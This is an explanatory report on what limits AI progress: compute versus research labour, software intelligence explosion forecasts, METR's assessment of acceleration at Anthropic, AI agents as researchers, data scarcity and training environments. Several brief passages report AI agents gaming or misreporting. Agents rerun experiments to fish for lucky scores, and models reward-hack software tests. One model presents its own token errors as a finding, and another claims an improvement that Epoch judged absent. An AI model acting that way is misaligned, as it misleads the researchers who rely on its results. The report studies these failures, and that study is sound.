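| Easy (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Hard (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

In the easy case, researchers use the extra thinking to choose better experiments, run smaller ones and make fewer mistakes. In the hard case, every promising idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute, so more ideas only add to the number waiting to be tested, and research never goes more than twice as fast.

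The rows differ by little more than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by more than a thousandfold with 10,000 times the labour. A company that has seen only modest changes in its workforce therefore can't easily tell which row applies to it.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers expected their progress to be 40% slower with a tenth of their compute. The equation that Tadepalli uses, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, implies a slowdown of about 65% for the same cut.

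### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute can easily replace people, the companies should have bought far more compute per employee. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per employee by about 2%.

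They found a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily. But they suspected that a fixed amount of compute becomes less useful for research as the leading models grow, because researchers need to test ideas at close to full size. When they instead measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, they got −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

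The two estimates differ because single operations got cheaper while full-scale experiments got more expensive. According to Epoch AI's trends, the cost of a full-scale run rises about 3.5-fold a year, while wages have risen much more slowly.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had to apply OpenAI's one-to-three ratio to every company and year, which meant assuming that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts include people who do no research, and they filled gaps in the salary data from sources such as job postings.

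The first estimate uses better data, but it treats raw compute as the right measure. If that were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. The scale of experiments therefore probably matters, though the study gives no reliable figure for how much. Whitfill and Wu also assume that researchers get no better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If AI systems learned to do that well, the same chips would allow many more useful experiments.

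The value of σ matters most once AI can do all the research itself. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms by

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^φ*F*^λ,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows along with *A*.

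Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive because φ and λ add up to more than 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments puts a ceiling on *F*, and the algorithms keep improving but at a falling percentage rate. Explosive growth would then require φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a fixed staff of human researchers could then have produced explosive growth without AI.

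### Acceleration without more chips

Forethought, a research organization, tried to estimate how far AI could improve its own software if the supply of chips stopped growing. It imagined a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour.

1. Software progress speeds up at once, by a factor of 2 to 32. The median is 8, far less than 900, because the new researchers share the same chips and partly duplicate each other's work.
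2. Better software then supplies more AI labour, which improves the software further. Progress keeps accelerating if each doubling of research labour yields more than one doubling of software. Forethought's median is 1.2 doublings, and it gives a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least at first.
3. The gains shrink as software approaches the most efficient design possible, which Forethought puts 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

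Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. It assumed software had supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress means six years' worth of software improvement. Its staff wrote that they did not put much faith in the specific numbers.

The result depends heavily on σ. Forethought set it at 1, the value in the earlier table at which extra labour always helps, but by less and less. Someone who thinks σ is closer to 0.5 could accept a twofold speed-up, the bottom of Forethought's range, but would expect progress to slow soon afterwards.

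Forethought's main evidence against such a tight limit is a survey of five researchers, who took the shortage of compute into account. When asked directly, they expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. When they estimated separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average rose to 14. None of them had experience of a 900-fold increase in a laboratory's labour to base either estimate on, and the higher one may include benefits they had first overlooked or count some benefits twice.

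Forethought acknowledges that other researchers are more sceptical. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while Forethought expected at least several. Sandberg's 2010 argument about discoveries that must come one after another suggests a further limit that more chips would not remove either.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, went further and assumed that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out software-only acceleration. They studied the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Both the time horizon and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. On their assumptions the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half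 as fast, the time horizon would too. But two trends that rise together cannot confirm the assumption, for the same reason that chess ratings and machine speeds could not show how much of the progress came from hardware.

A newer model, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out experiment compute, although he says it could be a bottleneck. His conclusions are therefore about when AI can replace human thinking in research, and they do not show that a company could keep accelerating with the chips it has.

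### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was the first detailed outside evidence from a leading company. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

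That last finding seems to count against a tight compute limit, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

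Tadepalli thinks AI's share was below half. Under the equation he uses, doubling the pace of progress through labour alone requires 3.5 times as much labour, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. METR (2026) had guessed the same figure in a July note. But if the company also doubles its compute for experiments, it needs only twice the labour. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add experiment compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that METR had credited AI with gains that came from the extra chips.

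An earlier argument by Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the equation, gives this some support. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast. By his equation, staff working at that speed would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, close to the pace METR later reported. Either AI became more useful than he expected, or something else, such as more compute, caused part of the acceleration. As long as Anthropic keeps adding chips, we cannot tell from its record what extra thinking would achieve without more chips.

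### AI systems as researchers

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more controlled test, in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a technique for the training that follows pretraining. Each agent had to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for the two models in the main test to have been trained on it.

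On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training. Adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported an improvement, but Owen and Bye concluded that its technique had not improved performance.

Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the network. Telling a small real improvement from a lucky run takes repeated trials, just as chess engine developers need thousands of games to confirm a gain of a few rating points. The agents had used some of their limited compute to exploit random variation instead of finding out what worked.

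Two newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several experiments failed. Neither matched the original result, nor did models that received the paper's text. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas, and not just having them, is still a bottleneck. More chips alone would not fix that, although each failed attempt would use a smaller share of the available compute.

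Other tests in 2026 found weaknesses that had little to do with compute. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent using GPT-5 beat the methods it started from in only one of 15 runs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concluded that compute was not the bottleneck for the agents it tested. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

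The AI company Prime Intellect had agents improve a training method without internet access. It found large differences between the models in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method, but the differences suggest that better judgement gets more out of each experiment, as we would expect if thinking can partly replace compute.

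These scores may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye wrote that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

AI has had more success where a program can score each attempt quickly. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, which wrote a faster version of a calculation used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The new version beat the best human one by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task called the result "legit" and said its strategy was similar to that of the best human programmers but better executed.

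### Faster algorithms and better learning methods

AI did much better in theoretical computer science that year. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier described that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the result means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables takes about *n*^2.25 operations. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37.

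The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest set of links connecting a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three researchers credited AI with the main ideas.

These problems have exact definitions. A correct algorithm for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) must give the right answer for every pair, and a mathematician can prove that it does without running it. Lean, a program that checks proofs, can verify each step. An AI system can therefore propose an argument, find the flaw and try again thousands of times without training a network.

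Nobody has a comparable definition of learning well from human writing. Whether a training method works depends on the text, the size of the network and the way its parts interact, so researchers have to train networks to find out. Each trial of a method like SDPO uses many hours of chip time and gives a noisy result, and a method that works on a small network may not work on a large one. An AI that is excellent at proofs could still make slow progress on such methods if it has few chips for experiments.

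Faster matrix multiplication could speed up neural networks, which spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, but the networks would learn no more from each example than before. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes about 10^12 multiplications, while 10,000^2.25 is only 10^9. However, the exponent describes how the work grows and leaves out fixed overheads, which in earlier algorithms of this kind were so large that nobody used them for tables of practical size. If the new algorithm avoided that problem, it would help an AI developer in the same way as a faster chip, by producing the same results with less computation.

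Discoveries made by pure reasoning also need compute when an AI does the reasoning. McCarthy needed only pencil and paper to look for better ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts the compute that runs the AIs doing the research separately from the compute for their experiments, and treats a shortage of either as a possible bottleneck.

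## 1984 to 2026: data and experience as a third constraint

Even with fast chips and an excellent learning method, a network still needs something to learn from. People have tried to supply it in three ways: typing in facts and rules by hand, collecting recorded examples such as books and labelled photographs, and letting programs act in an environment, such as a game or a simulated office, and learn from the results.

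### Cyc and knowledge entered by hand

Doug Lenat's early programs explored mathematics and won tournaments, but each stopped producing new ideas after a promising start, according to a history of his work at neonvagabond.xyz. He concluded that they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer as millions of statements, including ones too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that nobody can be in two places at once.

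In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed the limits of large programs on the labour of building them and on their brittleness, or failure on problems their builders had not foreseen. They wrote that machine learning, a possible way round both problems, had difficulty "scaling up" without a large base of real-world knowledge. They planned to build that base within a decade, after which Lenat expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading. In *CYC*, a midterm report, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might finish in five more years.

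It took much longer. Cyc had about a million rules in 1994 and eventually about 30 million statements, which took some 2,000 person-years and cost some $200 million. That is about $7 a statement, and 60 statements per person per working day. Turing had estimated that programming a thinking machine by hand would take 3,000 person-years, and had proposed his child machine to avoid that work. Cyc never began to teach itself on the scale Lenat had predicted.

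Lenat correctly saw that programs lacked everyday knowledge, but he was wrong that people had to enter it before a program could learn by reading. Language models started with no hand-entered facts and learned much of common sense by predicting the next word. Lenat could not have taken this approach in 1984, because a 1-MIPS computer would have needed about ten billion years to train GPT-3.

### More text or a cleverer method

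In the 2000s several researchers found that a simple program trained on more text could beat a more sophisticated one trained on less. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between commonly confused words, such as *then* and *than*. Their weakest program did better after training on a billion words than their best one did after a million. In 2005 Google greatly improved its translation of Arabic and Chinese by using a variant of a 17-year-old method with 1.8 trillion tokens of text.

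Alexander Wissner-Gross used the Google result as one of six cases in his 2016 Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*. For each advance, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm was proposed and how many years earlier the main dataset became available.

| Advance | Age of algorithm, years | Age of dataset, years |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
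| Google's translation program, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human performance at naming objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

He suggested that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that giving priority to them might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

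He used only six cases and chose them knowing how they had turned out. His way of dating them also favours datasets. Google collected its text in the year of its success, so the dataset's age would have been zero whatever had held the project back. He dated each algorithm from its oldest recognizable ancestor, although every system from 2005 onwards used a later variant. Deep Blue hardly fits, because its designers credited its chips and evaluation function, while the dataset in the table is a collection of grandmaster games. He also left out hardware. AlexNet's graphics chips were two years old and its photographs were three, so the same reasoning would make chips look like the limiting factor.

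Wissner-Gross thought existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardized examinations within a few years, if the machines were trained on the right data. Machines did pass such examinations in the early 2020s, but they used a network design from 2017, and training GPT-3 took about 600,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough for training, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for training on the same text several times. The paper gave an 80% range of 2026 to 2032 for the year when the largest training sets would use all of this text. Later papers sometimes quote only the early end of that range. For example, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter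 Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 2026.

In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, a forecast it has since revised once. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

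A rough check gives a date of 2028, in the middle of the newer range. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). That is about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows 3%. Under the 2022 balance between network size and text, four times the compute requires twice the text. A developer who started from Qwen3's training set and doubled it every year would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three years.

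Developers can move that date by departing from the balance. Many train small networks on extra text because small networks are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that an extreme version of this policy would have used up the stock by 2025. If developers instead keep enlarging the network after the text stops growing, they can benefit from up to about 100 times more compute before the gains level off.

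Good text is scarcer than text in general. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mixture that repeats the best web pages and machine-written text several times and leaves out large collections of medium-quality text that its developers could have used.

### Training with little text and plenty of computing

Kim and colleagues trained networks on only 200 million tokens to test how much unlimited computing could improve them. With the usual settings, it did not improve them much. A network that read the same text too many times memorized it and got worse at predicting new text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

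Much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorizing by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, helped. The best setting for the largest network was over 30 times the usual one. Training several networks from different random starts and averaging their predictions also helped. Three averaged networks of 300 million parameters did better than Kim and colleagues predicted for a single network of any size. The researchers estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the results of using both changes with ever larger networks.

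Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further by having each new network learn from the previous one as well as from the text. A reference method would need 12.9 times as much text to match the networks' performance. Training took 960 passes through 100 million tokens.

Replacing text this way takes a lot of compute. Baron and colleagues also used 100 million tokens, and found that results were predicted to worsen under earlier recipes once training went beyond about 10^19 operations. Their own recipe, which averages networks and adjusts the training settings with scale, kept improving, with a loss of 3.27 at 10^19 operations and just under 3.20 at 10^20. With fresh text, the scaling law of 2020 implies that ten times the compute would have lowered a loss of 3.27 to about 2.91. The comparison is rough because the texts and networks differ, but the extra compute seems to have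 reduced the loss by only about a fifth as much when the text stayed the same.

Changing the training method can also make up for some missing text. A standard language model predicts each word from the words before it, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden words in any order. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models overtake standard ones when both are trained on the same limited text enough times. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to hiding words at random, and reports that standard models do as well or better when trained with similar random disruption and weight decay.

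All these experiments used far less text than the estimated stock. Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens were less than a millionth of it, and the 10 billion in one of the diffusion tests were about a thirty-thousandth. Kim and colleagues predict that their savings will persist at larger scales, but nobody has published a test near the frontier. If a fivefold saving applied to the whole stock and the need for text doubled every year, the shortage would come a little over two years later.

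Developers can also use computing power to generate new training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. A new network trained on the mixture performed as if it had 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting machine-written explanations between the parts of each document raised the figure to 1.80. However, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new text, and its own training set was tens of thousands of times larger than the experiment's, so some of the gain may have come from that larger set. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not explain all of the gain.

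*It's All Training* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Researchers used language models to expand passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, then trained small networks only on this text. One network with 600 million parameters came within 0.7 percentage points of a similar-sized Qwen3 model on open-ended tasks and within 4.7 on multiple-choice ones. The networks used 80 to 700 times fewer training tokens than the models they were compared with. They did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, which rewriting the same articles could not provide.

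### Why games escaped the limit

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could score each game exactly and almost instantly without human help. It also played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. This matters because a learner that always wins or always loses can't tell from the results which of its choices were better.

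Other kinds of work meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Field | Source of feedback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Skill at one game is of little use elsewhere |
| Mathematics | A program that checks proofs | It cannot tell which statements are worth proving |
| Software | Tests that the code must pass | Tests miss bad design, and a program can cheat |
| Robotics | The physical world, or a simulator | Real trials are slow, and simulators are inexact |
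| Long office projects | Experts, marking schemes or eventual results | Feedback is expensive, late or disputable |

Mathematics is closest to a game. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it still needed human examples to start.

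Software tests check answers less reliably than proof checkers do. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and that 59.4% of 138 problems reviewers checked had substantial flaws. A network can also score well without solving the problem, which developers call reward hacking. For example, it can find the correct repair in a later version of the same code.

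A robot gets accurate feedback from the physical world, but slowly. AlphaGo Zero's first version played 4.9 million games in three days. A robot that needed a minute per attempt would take more than nine years to make that many attempts. A thousand robots could do it in under four days, if their owners could pay for the machines, the repairs and someone to reset each task. Simulated robots are faster and cheaper, but a network trained in simulation also learns the simulator's errors.

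Office projects can lack an automatic way to check the work. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, spending an hour grading each of a network's 64 attempts at one legal task would cost $25,600. Developers can avoid most of that cost by having an expert write a marking scheme once and a language model apply it, but the network may then learn to score well on the scheme without doing what the client needs.

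### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that most of the high-quality human text that could still improve a strong AI system was already in use or soon would be. They also argued that human writing does not contain discoveries people have not yet made, and that a fixed procedure for generating synthetic text would not help for long, because an improving system would outgrow it. They proposed that AI systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions, which become more informative as the system becomes more capable.

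Silver and Sutton also wanted to change how results are judged. When an expert rates a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, a system cannot learn to prefer ideas that the expert underrates. They called for "grounded rewards" based on measured outcomes, such as exam results for a tutor, heart rate and sleep for a health adviser, or the strength of a new material. A user would state a goal, and a network would choose and combine the measurements that fit it.

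They wrote that earlier systems that learned from experience succeeded in closed simulations but did not advance to open-ended problems. They thought current technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already powerful enough for that advance. On this view, AI was held back mainly by a lack of experience, partly by algorithms and little by hardware.

The proposal is strongest where measurements are quick and hard to fake. Silver and Sutton list many real-world signals, including profits, crop yields and carbon dioxide levels, but most arrive slowly and depend on much besides the system's actions. A company's profit might rise because a competitor failed. A learner needs many repetitions to separate its own effect from such accidents, but nobody can rerun a year the way AlphaGo Zero could replay a position.

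### Making and pricing training environments

AI companies have so far mostly built artificial worlds, called training environments, for their systems to practise in. Chris Barber and JS Denain of Epoch AI, who interviewed 18 people in this business, explain that an environment defines what a model can see and do, and that each task adds an instruction and a grader. A typical environment is a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program, and a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

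- A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000. A good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000.
- A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for difficult software work.
- In China, a recording of a person's actions in an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440), and a complete recording of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan, according to 虎嗅网.

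SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites.

Good tasks take a long time to make because they need so much checking. Builders revise a task many times to stop models from cheating, and they have to get the difficulty right. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, so that it has some successes to learn from. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one.

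Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates how much a developer then spends on using a task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. A bad $500 task could waste nearly five times its price in computing. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in persuading developers to pay more, but the arithmetic shows why more chips do little good without suitable tasks.

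Villalobos and colleagues had suggested that if data became the bottleneck, laboratories would start to spend more on data than on compute. By that test, data has not become the bottleneck. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. But spending is an imperfect measure. One founder told Barber and Denain that keeping up quality while producing more tasks was "the number one bottleneck", and a company short of people who can judge the work cannot quickly fix that with money.

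### Is data a separate constraint?

In Go and formal mathematics, data is hardly a separate constraint. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the result of every game, so a developer with a suitable algorithm can generate as many examples as its computing power allows. The proof checker let AlphaProof multiply its stock of proofs a thousandfold in the same way.

Algorithms can also reduce the need for data. An average student has met about 350 million words by college age, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), fewer than the number used in Cotra's comparison of GPT-3 with human lifetimes. Qwen3's training set contained roughly 80,000 times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because they also see and touch the things they hear about. Still, it suggests that a good enough learning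 method could need far less text than already exists, in which case the shortage of text is partly due to inadequate algorithms. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) invites researchers to look for such methods in a yearly contest whose main categories limit training to 100 million or 10 million words.

Studies of progress also mix the contributions of data, algorithms and computing. Most count the benefit of better training text as algorithmic progress, and developers often produce such text by using one network to select or rewrite documents for another, which takes computing.

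The distinction holds for facts that no rule implies and nobody has recorded. A network cannot infer the rest of the web from Wikipedia, and a developer cannot compute whether a particular client would have accepted a report. Someone has to ask or run the experiment, then wait for the result. Serving a million users instead of a thousand gives an automated health adviser more results to learn from, but if those results take six months to appear, it can still check the effects of its latest advice only twice a year.

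## 2025 and 2026: more compute for present methods, or a new idea?

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, so it is a fairly direct test of human-level ability at work done on a computer. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best AI agent did only 2.5% of the projects at least as well as a human professional. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The next best model in Anthropic's table scored 21.3%, so much of the rise came with that one model.

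Researchers disagree about what is still needed to reach human-level AI. Some expect larger training runs and steady refinement of present methods to be enough. Others think present methods lack something important that more chips will not provide.

### What the best systems can do

METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the time it takes skilled people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and most of the tasks involve software and are checked automatically. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

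METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 because its old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of leading models doubles every 3.6 months. METR (2026) earlier gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

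The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. A blogger tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) by varying the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An estimated horizon of 40 hours might then be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

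Doubling the length of a task also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Models' time horizons could therefore rise quickly from two minutes to 30 without the models improving much. But the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this does not explain why horizons have grown faster since then.

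METR's update also included work that depends on judgement, and the models did worse on it. The models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave models its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI sets for employees, but that every piece of work would have needed revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the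 models. Epoch AI had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models still did not meet the employee standard. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that is much better at some things than at others. A system that can do two-fifths of a set of freelance projects is still well short of doing nearly all intellectual work.

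### The case for present methods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has believed since 2017 that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs. His memo *The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis* lists these inputs, which include the amount of computation, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and a goal that remains useful as training grows, such as predicting the next word or earning rewards for correct answers. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, Amodei said training with rewards was showing the same steady gains as text prediction had.

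He also responded to people who find it suspicious that a language model reads so much more than a person. He compared pretraining to something between evolution and a person's own learning. A baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network starts with random parameters, so the network has more to learn. Once trained, the network can learn a good deal from the material in its context without any change to its parameters.

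The best evidence for Amodei's side is that the trends have continued. A 40-hour horizon would have to double 5.6 times to reach a work year of 2,000 hours. If each doubling took 3.6 months, leading models would complete year-long tasks by about the middle of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, they would do so in early 2030. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's study of Anthropic puts AI less than a year from doing all of the research that improves AI, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

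These projections assume that the inputs keep growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs have grown fivefold a year. These runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers give them a rising share of it, so eventually either the runs must grow more slowly or the supply must grow faster.

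A more basic doubt is whether skill at work that a program can check carries over to work that it can't, such as choosing a good research direction. The Remote Labor Index is evidence that some of it does, because people judge its projects and many have no single right answer. METR's and Epoch AI's results suggest that less carries over to planning research.

### Sutskever and Sutton on learning

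Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, thinks the missing ability is generalization, or applying what one has learned to new situations. He said in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (Patel, 2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career.

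Sutskever divided recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research after that. Scaling appealed to companies because they knew a larger training run would bring some improvement, whereas research might bring none. He doubted that 100 times more compute would transform AI. He also argued that researchers don't need the largest computers to find an important idea, since AlexNet was trained on only two graphics chips.

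One idea Sutskever discussed was a better value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. When a model works for hours and gets feedback only at the end, it is hard to determine which of its thousands of steps helped. AlphaGo had a value function for Go, and he suggested that emotions may do something similar for people.

He expected present methods to keep improving for a while and then stall, and a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years. A year later, the methods had not stalled, and the Remote Labor Index score had risen sixteenfold from a very low start. But his forecast allowed for further improvement, and the failures at judgement are roughly what poor generalization would produce. A clearer test would be whether models need less practice to learn each new kind of work, which none of these scores measures.

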